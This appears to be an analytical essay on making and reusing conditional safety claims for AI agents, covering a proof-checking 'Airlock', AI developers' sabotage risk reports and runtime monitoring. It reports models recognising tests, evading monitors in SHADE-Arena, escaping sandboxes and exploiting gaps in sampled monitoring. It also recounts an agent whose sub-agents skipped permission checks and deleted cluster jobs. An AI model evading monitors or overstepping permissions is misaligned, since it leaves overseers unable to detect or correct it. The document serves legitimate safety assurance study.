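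Cliff Jones had already built this step-by-step view into his 1983 rely–guarantee method for programs that run at the same time and share data. A rely condition limits the changes that other programs may make in a single step, and a guarantee condition limits the program's own changes. *Reasoning about Interference (or lack thereof)* (Jones, 2016) gives a rule for two programs that each rely on exactly what the other guarantees. If each program achieves its own result under these conditions, the pair achieves both results.

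In one of his examples, several programs delete unwanted elements from a shared set. Each program deletes its own share, guarantees that it will only remove elements, and relies on the others to do the same. If one program could put elements back, elements that another had already deleted might reappear in the set. Hayes and Jones, in *A Guide to Rely/Guarantee Thinking*, describe the method as compositional, which means engineers can verify each program separately and then combine the results.

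Circular rules are easy to get wrong. Abadi and Lamport consider a simple rule under which the whole system meets the guarantees if each component meets its guarantee under its assumption and the guarantees together imply the assumptions. The rule fails when every assumption and guarantee is a statement that can never be true, because the conditions then hold trivially but the system cannot meet the guarantees. This is the danger of contradictory premises again, and the correct theorem needs further conditions to exclude it.

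A correct rule can also fail to prove something true. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* gives simple pairs of programs with properties that several established rules cannot prove, mostly properties that require something to happen eventually. So if the retailer cannot justify a circle with one of these rules, the combination may still be safe, but the retailer needs another argument to show it.

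### Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents in more detail than earlier work on contracts. Its contract is closer to the everyday kind, because two parties agree to it, but it is written in a formal language. In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send the passport only to the designated consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

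The agent plans and acts as usual, but it must attach to every tool call a mathematical proof that the call keeps to the contract whatever the outside services return. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and only then makes the call. Nobody needs to trust the agent, because the Airlock can easily check a proof even when it was hard to find. For example, if the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book a room for 500, it has to prove that 900 + 500 ≤ 2,000.

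The guarantee depends on seven assumptions. "Records" here means the Airlock's description of the relevant facts, such as the money committed so far.

| Assumption | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Sound checking | If the checker accepts a proof, the statement it proves is true. |
| Coverage | The model of each tool includes every change to the records that can occur while the tool runs, including changes from outside. |
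| Initialisation and control | The Airlock's own control routine starts the contract only when its conditions hold, and keeps to them between the agent's calls. |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs as specified and makes a call only if it has accepted a proof for that exact call. |
| Fidelity | The records stay true of the world. |
| Adequacy | If the records are true of the world and meet the contract's conditions, the world is safe. |
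| Isolation | The agent can affect the records and the world only through calls that the Airlock makes. |

These assumptions concern the Airlock, the tools, the outside services and the contract, not the agent's aims or reasoning, so someone other than the agent can answer for each one.

### From compliant records to a safe world

Ciliberto and colleagues write s for the records and w for the world. C(s) means that the records meet the contract's conditions, ρ(w, s) means that the records are true of the world, and Safe(w) means that the world is safe in the way the parties intended. Adequacy is then the statement:

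ρ(w, s) and C(s) ⇒ Safe(w)

The inference from C(s) and ρ(w, s) to Safe(w) has the same form as Zave and Jackson's rule that a specification and facts about the world must together entail the requirement. A proof that Safe(w) holds at every moment must establish that C(s) and ρ(w, s) hold at every moment, which it does by induction over the Airlock's operations.

The control routine starts the contract only when C(s) holds. Suppose C(s) also holds when some later operation begins. If the operation is a tool call, the Airlock has accepted a proof for it (execution integrity), so it is true that the contract's conditions hold in every state of the records that the tool's model allows (sound checking). The model includes every state that can actually occur (coverage), so C(s) holds throughout the call. If the operation is a control step, the third assumption replaces the proof. Either way, C(s)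 still holds when the next operation begins.

Fidelity ensures that the records are true of the world when the contract starts and that each operation keeps them true, so ρ(w, s) holds until the contract closes. Since C(s) also holds throughout this period, adequacy gives Safe(w) at every moment in it. This result, the world-safety theorem, uses every assumption except isolation.

The Airlock also requires the agent to prove that a tool's model allows at least one state for a call. If the model allowed none, "every allowed state meets the conditions" would be trivially true, whatever the call did. Abadi and Lamport had to exclude the same kind of trivial case.

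A ledger for payments shows how someone could establish fidelity in practice. The ledger has an entry for each payment instruction, with an identifier, a payee and a spending limit. The payment tool adds the entry first and sends the instruction to the provider afterwards. For each identifier, let r be the limit in the ledger, u the limit that the provider has issued, and a the amount that anyone has charged. The records are true of the world if, for every identifier:

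a ≤ u ≤ r

Adding up the entries shows that total charges cannot exceed the ledger total. If the contract keeps the ledger total within the budget, actual spending stays within the budget too.

Two conditions keep the inequality true. First, only the Airlock's tools may send instructions. Each tool must record an entry in the ledger before sending an instruction, never remove or lower an entry, and reuse the same identifier when it retries. Second, the provider must refuse charges above an instruction's limit. A tool that recorded spending only when a receipt arrived would violate the first condition, because the provider might already have paid an instruction missing from the ledger. The refund agent's retry feature also needed the identifier to be reused.

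Adequacy is a harder problem for the refund agent. A ledger can cap the retailer's total refunds, but the safety property limits only wrong refunds. The retailer's large refunds alone come to far more than 10,000 euros a month, so a cap high enough to allow them would not keep wrong refunds within the limit. To limit wrong refunds, the ledger would also have to record whether each customer was entitled to the money.

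For judgements like this, the parties can appoint an "expert", such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as true. The agent could then prove that the expert approved a refund. The proof would not show that the expert's verdicts on customers' claims are correct, so the developer would still need evidence from testing.

### One justification for every agent

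Without isolation, coverage and fidelity would depend on the particular agent. If an agent could issue payments directly while one of the Airlock's tools was running, the tool's model would have to include those payments among the changes that can occur during the run. An engineer could model that one agent's behaviour, but would have to redo the work for the next agent. The model could instead include everything that any agent might do, but if that included breaking the contract during every call, no agent could prove that any call was safe.

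Isolation avoids this by removing the agent's direct access. The paper suggests a sandbox that can connect only to the company that runs the language model and has no access to the Airlock's files, memory or passwords. It then compares the real system with a reference version in which the agent's processes are stopped while a tool runs. Under isolation, nothing the agent does during the run changes the world, the records or the running tool. How these change depends only on their current values and the tool's fixed input, so anything that can happen in the real system can also happen in the reference version. An engineer who establishes coverage and fidelity for the reference version has therefore established them for every agent.

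The retailer could therefore replace the refund agent's language model without a new argument about the payment tool, but it would still need new evidence about the model's judgement. Isolation also doesn't stop other people with access, such as an employee who knows the provider's password, from issuing payments outside the ledger.

Ciliberto and colleagues conclude that, because of isolation, none of the assumptions depends on the agent. This is true of the logic, but the evidence for isolation may still depend on the agent. A sandbox that holds a weak agent may have a gap that a more capable agent finds, and OpenAI stopped relying on sandboxing alone after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anyone who reuses the justification with a much more capable agent should therefore retest the sandbox, but the theorem needs no change.

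### Modules and their side effects

Tools can be packaged into capability modules to avoid a new proof for every contract. A module contains its tools, the records they use, an account of what the records mean, and a description of what may change while the module is idle. For a payment module, this description has to allow for charges from earlier instructions, which may arrive at any time.

Two modules keep their guarantees when combined if every combined operation changes each module's part of the world and records only in ways that module's author had already allowed for. This condition has been compared to rely–guarantee reasoning. When it holds, the modules' separate proofs of coverage and fidelity also prove that the combined tools have coverage and preserve fidelity.

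Separate records are not enough to make two modules compatible. Suppose the retailer combines a payment module with an order module that can cancel orders. The modules share no records, but the shop's software automatically refunds the customer whenever someone cancels an order. The payment module's author had excluded any payment that the module's own tool did not issue. When the order module cancels an order, it triggers such a payment, so the modules are incompatible and P3 is also false. The retailer could switch off automatic refunds or have someone verify the two modules together.

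A record can become false without anyone changing it. If a hotel cancels a confirmed booking, an entry saying that the hotel is holding the room becomes false, while an entry saying that the hotel confirmed the booking remains true. A developer who adds records to an existing set of modules therefore has to check that the old tools keep the new records true.

The combination theorem does not cover adequacy. If the retailer used two payment providers, each with its own ledger and a cap of 10,000 euros, both modules could work perfectly while the retailer paid out 20,000 euros. Someone has to add the condition that the two ledgers together stay within the limit, and prove that it is enough. The control routine also needs a separate proof for each contract.

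The remaining conditions form a tree under the claims they support, and each is marked as proved, assigned to someone, mitigated or accepted as a risk. If a payment provider changes its rules on who may submit instructions, the parties can use the tree to find every contract that relied on the old rules.

### What Lean checked and what nobody has tested

Ciliberto and colleagues formalised their framework in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check proofs, and published the definitions and checked proofs with the code. A machine check is useful because arguments about combined guarantees contain many small conditions. Lamport later wrote that the details of his theorems with Abadi were hard to get right. A referee who read their proofs closely found three minor errors. Two arose when Lamport and Abadi changed one part of a proof and forgot a corresponding change elsewhere, and Lean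 would reject a proof with that kind of mismatch.

But Lean checks only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. It cannot check that a payment provider enforces its limits or that a contract expresses what its parties want. For example, a travel contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. An agent could then prove every call correct and still book the hotel for the wrong dates.

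The paper does not evaluate the system in practical use. It lists what a trial should measure: whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs before their requests expire, and whether the system completes enough useful work at an acceptable cost. It adds that a trial must count rejected calls and completed tasks as well as violations, since a system that rejected every call would never break a contract. The theorems guarantee that the agent does nothing forbidden, but not that it finishes its task. They also cover only one agent under one contract, and the paper leaves the case of several agents acting on shared resources to a second paper.

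## Reusing a claim for another model or another deployment

The refund agent's claim covers release 1 at one retailer. The developer will soon want to replace the language model with a newer one, and other retailers will want to buy the agent. Each time, someone has to decide whether the old claim still applies or the developer must argue the case again.

Arguing a safety claim again for a new model or deployment can take a lot of work. Anthropic spent six months on its first safety case about a model that might act against its developer's interests, and collected information from hundreds of people (Bowman, 2025, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*). By the time it finished, Anthropic had released three newer models. An author can save some of this work by stating a scope of applicability, which is the models, uses and period for which the author says the conditional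 claim holds.

### Thirteen conditions for a later model

Anthropic (2025) completed that safety case, its pilot sabotage risk report, in October 2025. It defines sabotage as a model's own harmful actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. The argument relies on the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, and Anthropic's monitoring and security.

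Anthropic wanted the report to cover later models too. Fine-tuning, the late stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, can change a model's goals considerably, so a good result for one model may not hold for the next. Anthropic therefore listed thirteen conditions that must remain true for the report to cover a later model, with examples of what would put each in doubt.

| What has to remain true | Example of what would put it in doubt |
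|---|---|
| Anthropic has run an alignment audit (tests for harmful goals and behaviour) on every widely used new model | Staff start using a newly fine-tuned model widely |
| Anthropic knows of no consistent harmful goals beyond those it has discussed | A new audit finds something concerning |
| The audit can find dangerous goals in models up to Opus 4's level | A model that passed the audit attempts an egregiously harmful action |
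| Anthropic's tests can detect a talent for deception that would defeat the audit | A new method cuts a model's failure rate on a sabotage test to less than half of Opus 4's |
| The model has no new abilities that would defeat the audit | Its reasoning improves by at least three months' worth of early-2025 progress |
| The model is not much weaker than its size and training suggest | Its scores peak early in fine-tuning and then decline without explanation |
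| Many forms of monitoring show what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff can see its behaviour in a risky setting |
| People take part in all critical safety and security research | The model does nearly all the work in one area, and no expert reviews it closely |
| Hidden backdoors are hard to insert into Anthropic's software | A model of similar ability inserts one that works |
| The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are hard to steal | A model of similar ability gets them out |
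| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Credible reports that a government using Claude relies on any language model in this way |
| No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Credible information that one does, if Anthropic cannot stop it |
| Progress is gradual | A new model has at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last |

Several of these premises concern deployment, so a model can fall outside the report's scope without changing. If another AI company began using Opus 4 at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's, the report would no longer cover the model. Anthropic does not require a new audit for a small "patch" that uses less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute, provided it expects no change in the model's alignment.

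Anthropic changed the list of conditions in its February 2026 risk report, which centres on Claude Opus 4.6. It dropped the condition about other AI developers, writing that it expected some of them to use the model, and analysed that risk separately. It added a condition about safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring. Anthropic would be concerned if a model scored above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting it.

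### The evidence for including Opus 4.1

Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 in the meantime. It reviewed the thirteen conditions for Opus 4.1 and concluded that the pilot report covered the new model. It also ran a shortened audit, which included SHADE-Arena, and found no major new reason for concern. For six of the conditions, it said only that the release of Opus 4.1 changed nothing. On gradual progress, it described a moderate improvement and redacted some of the details.

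METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had access to the redacted text for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agrees that the sabotage risk is low, that it would also be low for other models within the scope, and that Opus 4.1 is one of those models.

METR used unpublished evidence to reach that last judgement. Anthropic had given it details of how the two models differ, estimates of the growth in "effective compute" between models (the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms), and answers to a checklist of assumptions. METR considered the model details and compute estimates the only redactions that mattered to its assessment. It accepted Anthropic's commercial reasons for not publishing them but could not directly verify the compute estimates.

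A reader of the public report can therefore see the threshold for gradual progress but not the figures that would show whether Opus 4.1 is below it. The reader has to trust METR, which had to trust Anthropic's estimates. Publishing the threshold is still useful, because a regulator with the power to demand the figures could check them against it.

Anthropic excluded its other two new models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had additional capabilities, and both models were more likely than earlier ones to recognise that they were being tested. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use if the model can tell the two apart. Anthropic thought the report would need at least minor revisions to cover either model.

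### The premise that a weaker model is no more dangerous

A shorter way to extend a claim is to argue that if a model is safe, any less capable model is safe too. Anthropic did this in the February 2026 report's section on automated research, which addresses the danger that AI will speed up technical progress more than society can cope with. It argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. It covered its other models in one sentence, on the grounds that they had "weaker general capabilities".

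METR describes the claim as applying to Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR considered the sample too small and the question badly framed. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and expected a revised version to address this and other problems. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

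If METR had had only the report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic's argument for every other model the section covers depends on the evidence about Opus 4.6, so if that evidence is too weak, it is too weak for those models as well.

In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 compared it in the same way with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that was not on general release. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability and Mythos Preview scored 158.3, though these scores came from 11 tests instead of the 25 used for earlier launches. For automated research, Anthropic concluded that its analysis of Mythos Preview "bounds the case" for Opus 4.8.

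A simple model shows what this reasoning leaves out. Suppose the risk R depends on a system's capabilities c, its inclination to cause harm p, the access it has a, and the safeguards around it s. Suppose also that R rises with c, p and a, and falls with s. Then for a second system, marked with a dash:

c′ ≤ c, p′ ≤ p, a′ ≤ a and s′ ≥ s ⇒ R(c′, p′, a′, s′) ≤ R(c, p, a, s)

If the second system is less capable, it follows only that c′ ≤ c. It can still pose more risk if it is more prone to causing harm, has more access, or runs with fewer safeguards.

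All of these can vary independently of capability. For one of its models for the American government, Anthropic lightly fine-tuned Sonnet 4.5 to refuse fewer requests. It found that the resulting model went along with misuse significantly more often, in some cases more than Anthropic had intended, but was little or no more deceptive. Opus 4.8, unlike Mythos Preview, was available to anyone, so Anthropic had to consider two additional risks, that the model might undermine research at other AI developers and that it might undermine decisions in major governments.

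Even c′ ≤ c is hard to establish, because c stands for many abilities. A model with a lower average score can be better at the task that matters. When Anthropic let the monitor in SHADE-Arena read the models' reasoning, the older and generally weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed the harmful task unnoticed in 11% of attempts, while Opus 4 never did. Opus 4 kept mentioning the harmful task in its reasoning, although its instructions told it not to. Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 3.7 in the other two versions of the test. In the February 2026 report, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored higher than Opus 4.6 on one of the virology tests for dangerous biological knowledge.

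Developers may also build models for narrow purposes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post about the report's August 2026 edition, the blogger thezvi says that an unreleased Anthropic model scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He guesses that Anthropic deliberately left out some general skills. If he is right, a ranking by general capability would understate this model's ability as a researcher.

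Weaker models can also be harder to assess. Anthropic applies lighter protections against chemical and biological misuse to Haiku 4.5 than it requires for models as capable as Opus 4, so it evidently considers Haiku less capable. But the pilot report on Opus 4 does not cover Haiku, because Haiku recognises tests more often.

For the refund agent, a less capable model can be riskier, contrary to the assumption that risk rises with capability. Suppose the agent wrongly pays out 8,000 euros a month in refunds of 200 euros or less, and the developer replaces its language model with a smaller, cheaper one. The smaller model is worse at most things, including spotting forged receipts. If it wrongly pays out 50% more, the retailer loses 12,000 euros a month, which exceeds the limit.

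The refund agent is safe because it is good at its job, whereas Anthropic argues that its model is unable to do the dangerous thing in automated research. A weaker model will also be unable to do it, provided it is weaker at that particular task, but it may not have the same good judgement. So the comparison with Mythos Preview is reasonable for automated research, but it couldn't have settled whether Opus 4.8 would sabotage anything. Anthropic also ran a new alignment assessment, which found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessor on most measures but talked more often about being tested, and it analysed the two new risks separately.

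### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU has written this kind of comparison into the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to show they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. A signatory can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. For example, it does not have to arrange an independent external evaluation. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework or its report on the model.

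To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and there must be no known difference in the models' architecture, capabilities, inclinations, access or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. The developer needs detailed information about the reference model, so that model will usually be one of the developer's own.

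The Code therefore covers all four inequalities, which is better than comparing capabilities alone. Its weakness is that it considers only "known" differences. The benchmarks may be lightweight, and a developer that runs few other tests will know of few differences. The exemption from external evaluation also removes one of the people most likely to find a difference the developer missed.

### Selling a component to an unknown buyer

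In the cases so far, the model has changed while the developer has kept control of it. When a second retailer buys the refund agent, the software stays the same but the deployment changes, and the developer may know nothing about the new retailer. Suppliers of car parts, railway equipment and security products have had this problem for decades, and each industry has a procedure for it.

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. A company that designs a microcontroller often doesn't know which cars will contain it, so the standard allows the company to develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". The company assumes what the car will require of the chip and what other parts will surround it, designs the chip to fit those assumptions, and supplies them with the product, usually in a safety manual. For instance, it may assume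 that a separate timer will restart the chip if it stops responding.

The integrator, who builds the chip into a vehicle system, then has to check these assumptions against the real design. If the car has no such timer, the integrator can't use the supplier's safety argument as it stands and has to add a timer, have the chip changed, or show that the difference does not matter.

The European railway signalling standard EN 50129 uses "safety-related application conditions", which are rules that a user must follow for a product's safety case to apply. For example, a signalling unit might be safe only if maintenance staff test a certain circuit every year. The manufacturer states this condition in the unit's safety case. When another company builds the unit into a signalling system, that company's safety case must either show that the condition is met or pass it on to the customer. If each company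 follows this rule, the requirement for a yearly test reaches the railway that employs the maintenance staff.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, separates the product from its surroundings more sharply. The vendor writes a security target, which lists assumptions about where the product will run, for example that administrators are trustworthy and that nobody can physically tamper with the device. An independent laboratory takes these assumptions as given when it tests the product, and the buyer has to make them true by following the product's guidance documents.

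Buyers can easily overlook such assumptions. In 2002, Microsoft obtained a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000 under a profile that assumed users were well managed and not hostile. So it gave little assurance to a company whose computers faced determined attackers on the internet.

| Scheme | Where the supplier states its premises | Who confirms them |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (cars) | Assumptions that come with the component, usually in a safety manual | The integrator, before relying on the supplier's argument |
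| EN 50129 (railways) | Application conditions in the safety case | Each user in turn, who meets a condition or passes it on in writing |
| Common Criteria (IT security) | Assumptions in the security target | The buyer, with no check by the laboratory |

The railway rule would suit the refund agent best. It requires a written answer for every premise, so a retailer cannot leave one out without someone noticing. If the second retailer lets people buy without an account, then P1, that requests come only from logged-in customers, is false. The retailer could make customers create an account before asking for a refund, or the developer could test the agent with anonymous requests and issue a new claim.

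Suppose the second retailer also pays a call centre to review refunds above 200 euros. The retailer can't show by itself that P2 holds, so it makes P2 a requirement in its contract with the call centre. It still needs evidence that the call centre keeps to the contract, because requiring P2 does not make it true.

These schemes work best when suppliers know which assumptions matter. Chip designers can list the voltages and temperatures a chip needs, but the refund agent's developer cannot list everything about a shop that might affect how a language model judges requests. The second retailer may sell furniture, for which damage claims are common and photographs are hard to judge. A retailer could confirm that every listed premise holds and still have a mix of requests the developer never tested, so it should run the agent on a sample of its own past requests before relying on the claim, even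 if the developer has not asked it to.

### Instructions for use under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act creates a similar handover for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or create risks. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures, the system's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs. Many of these statements would be premises in a conditional claim.

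Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. It must also monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed.

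Article 26 goes further than Common Criteria by making it a legal duty to follow the instructions, but it does not require the deployer to record, before use begins, how it meets each condition in them. An employer could assign a trained person to check job rejections, and follow the instructions in good faith, without finding out whether that person has time to read the rejections. Under the railway rule, the employer would have to write down why it believes the check takes place.

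The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will probably not apply to the refund agent, since paying refunds is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The agent's developer and the retailers would have to agree to similar duties by contract.

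### When a claim should end

The retailer can no longer rely on a conditional claim if a premise becomes false, or if the system or its use moves outside the scope, where the developer makes no claim. The retailer may be able to make the premise true again, but only the developer can extend the scope.

| Change | Example at the retailer | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's supplier releases an update | The claim ends until the developer has tested the agent with the update |
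| Tools | An engineer lets the agent issue vouchers | P3 is false. The engineer removes the tool, or the developer makes a new claim that covers vouchers |
| Use | The shop starts selling concert tickets, which have different refund rules | The claim does not cover tickets until the developer has tested such requests |
| Time | Six months pass | The claim ends even if nobody has noticed a change |

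A claim needs a time limit because some changes are invisible to both sides. For instance, fraudsters may find and share a message that persuades the agent to pay. The retailer would see no change in its own software or procedures, and P1 to P4 would still hold. Common Criteria certificates now normally last five years, which would be far too long for a system whose language model may change several times a year. Anthropic plans a new risk report every three to six months.

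In its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google sets an alert threshold below each capability level it considers dangerous. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google presumes that the models it builds before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level. This presumption is stronger than the one about weaker models, because it covers untested models that may be more capable than the one tested.

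Whether it is safe depends on the pace of progress. Let L be the dangerous level, A the alert threshold, g the fastest plausible gain per month, and T the number of months between tests. A model just below A cannot reach L before the next test if:

g × T < L − A

Suppose the dangerous level is 100 points and the alert threshold is 80. If capability rises by 5 points a month, it takes four months to go from the threshold to the dangerous level. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, it takes only two, so with tests four months apart, capability could reach the dangerous level two months before the next test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for one level of cyber capability, so Google could not rely on the presumption for that level.

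Anthropic's conditions avoid part of this problem because an event, such as a fivefold increase in reinforcement learning, can end the claim at any time. But outsiders usually can't see such events, so a developer can also set an expiry date, which anyone can check, and end the claim at whichever comes first. The refund agent's claim would then end after six months or at the next change of model.

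The trigger should also be hard to dispute. Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments". This is clearer than asking each time whether a model has become dangerous, although someone still has to decide whether a new model is more capable than Opus 4.5.

When a claim ends, a developer can reuse some of the work behind it. Under Common Criteria, a vendor describes what it has changed and what the changes affect. It can keep its certificate after minor changes, but major ones require a new evaluation. Similarly, the refund agent's developer would only have to repeat the tests of the agent's judgement after switching to a new language model.

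### Reusing an argument without its evidence

Developers can also reuse the structure of a safety case. Lee and colleagues distinguish templates, which lay out a whole safety case with gaps for the details, from patterns, which are smaller pieces of argument for recurring problems. One of their patterns is for systems that change after release, and another is for systems that have no right answers to test against. Feakins and colleagues note that the British AI Security Institute's templates build directly on parts of Clymer and colleagues' framework.

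A template such as "system M is safe because it passed tests T, and T cover the situations that M will meet" makes no claim about a real system until someone fills in M and T. A second developer that borrows the template learns what it has to show but gains no evidence. By contrast, a retailer that reuses the refund agent's claim can also rely on the developer's tests, provided that it stays within the claim's scope and discharges the premises.

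A completed template looks like a finished argument, so a developer might not notice that its system needs a premise the template leaves out. A template written for chatbots, for example, would have no blank for P3, because chatbots can't move money. Anthropic was careful about this in the pilot report, where it called its analysis of Opus 4.1 a worked example and not a precise template for later models.

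Lee and colleagues also propose a registry in which public agencies could store and share verified safety cases. Suppose an agency finds another agency's verified case for an AI system that assesses bids for government contracts. If it uses the same system, it can reuse the claim, but it has to show that the premises hold in its own offices. If it uses a different system, it can reuse only the argument and must produce all the evidence itself. A registry entry would need to state the scope and expiry date clearly, or the second agency could take the verified argument to mean that its own system had been verified.

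## Why some premises cannot be checked once a system is in use

A retailer can confirm every premise on the day it switches on the refund agent, but one of them can become false a week later. To keep relying on the claim, the retailer has to notice when that happens. For any deployment premise, it can ask what observation would show the premise to be false, who could make that observation, and how soon.

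The developer has already named an observation that would refute each of P1 to P4. Who could make it, and when, depends on how the retailer runs its shop. For example:

| Premise | Who could see that it is false | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| P1: requests come only from logged-in customers | The web team, from the session log | Within minutes, if software checks every request |
| P2: a person reviews every refund above 200 euros before payment | The payments team, by comparing when someone opened each request with when the money left | The next morning |
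| P3: the agent can move money only through the refund tool | The accountant, on finding a voucher that nobody can explain | At the end of the month |
| P4: every refund is logged | The accountant, by comparing the log with the bank statement | When the statement arrives |

The delay matters because losses build up during it. Suppose reviewers stop opening requests on the first of the month, and one in twenty of the thousand large refunds that month is wrong. That makes fifty wrong refunds a month, or ten every six days. If wrong refunds of 200 euros or less already cost the retailer 8,000 euros a month, it has only 2,000 euros to spare, and six days of wrong large refunds, at more than 200 euros each, would exceed that. A daily check of P2 would leave the retailer time to act, but a monthly one would not.

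An observation is useful for checking a premise only if its probability depends on whether the premise is true. For instance, a lack of complaints is poor evidence for P2 because customers who receive money they are not owed rarely complain.

The retailer cannot verify a premise if nothing it can observe during use would confirm or refute it. Someone else may still be able to check that premise easily.

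### No access

The second retailer pays a call centre to review its large refunds, so it relies on P2 but cannot see the reviewers' screens. The call centre's manager could find out in an afternoon whether the reviewers read the requests, but the retailer receives only their approvals, which look the same either way.

AI developers are often in the retailer's position. A developer that lets people download its model's weights cannot see how they use the model, because the copies run on other people's computers. If the developer claims that the model is safe provided users keep a content filter on, it cannot check whether they do. A company that runs the model on its own servers can check the filter, but the developer would need the company's permission to look.

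Developers know more about models that run on their own computers, but they still don't know everything. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it knew less about how outsiders used its models than about how its own staff did. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, Anthropic intends to start keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. A cyberattack or an attempt to develop a weapon can consist of requests that each look harmless, so Anthropic has to compare many requests over time to recognise it. It has already caught several attacks this way in which someone used a customer's stolen account or password against that customer.

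Readers of Anthropic's risk reports have even less access. Anthropic describes the simple ways to switch off its internal monitoring only in the unredacted August report, to keep them out of search engines and training data. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from judging how easily a model could avoid the monitoring.

### No record

Suppose the retailer's payment software records when each payment was made but not when a reviewer opened the request. In March, an auditor asks whether the January reviews took place before payment. Nobody can tell by then, although someone watching the reviewers in January could have.

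Anthropic had a similar problem with one of its own agents, as rud.is recounts from the August report. The company did not log one employee's AI use, and that employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs from the cluster. Anthropic discovered the agents through this deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record to confirm this.

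A record is also of little use if nobody reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads both prompts and answers, covers 0.2% of the tool-using internal traffic that comes from outside the common coding tools. If a model commits n harmful acts in this traffic and the monitor picks its sample at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is:

1 − 0.998ⁿ

The chance is 0.2% for a single act, and the model would have to commit 347 acts before the chance reached one half. Anthropic's other monitor may catch some of these acts first. But the company admits, in a passage thezvi quotes, that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps in the monitoring. A model that misbehaved only in those gaps could do so any number of times without the monitors detecting it.

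### "Staff eventually read every alert"

Some premises cannot be checked even by an observer who sees everything and keeps perfect records. Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that studies monitors, programs that check whether a running system has a given property. A monitor has data only on what has happened so far, but the property concerns the whole run, which computer scientists usually treat as endless. The monitor can therefore report a violation or a success only once nothing that happens later could change that result.

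A property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, later events could still settle whether the property holds. Formally, a property φ is monitorable if every finite history u has a finite continuation v such that either every infinite run beginning with uv satisfies φ, or none does.

P1 is monitorable because an anonymous request could arrive at any point and would make P1 permanently false. The monitor can report that failure immediately, but it can never report that P1 will always hold.

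Now suppose the refund tool alerts the retailer's fraud team whenever a customer asks for three refunds in a day, and the developer relies on the premise that staff eventually read every alert. However many alerts are unread, the team could still read them later, so the monitor can never report a violation. Even if the team has read every alert so far, it might never read the next one, so the monitor can never report success either. This premise is therefore not monitorable.

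Abadi and Lamport's distinction between kinds of failure explains the difference. A property that can fail only at a particular instant is always monitorable, because the monitor can report any violation when it happens, or report success at once if no course of events could violate the property. A team that never reads an alert does not fail at any particular instant, but with a 24-hour deadline it would fail when the 24 hours ran out.

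Real deployments end. The refund agent's claim, for example, expires after six months, so the retailer could take "eventually" to mean "before the claim expires". The retailer could then refute the premise, but perhaps only on the last day, after six months of losses.

The definition also assumes that the monitor observes the events that matter. The session log shows that someone logged in with a customer's password, but not who typed it. If a thief used the password, P1 is false in the sense the developer intended, but the log looks normal.

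### What would have happened, and what will

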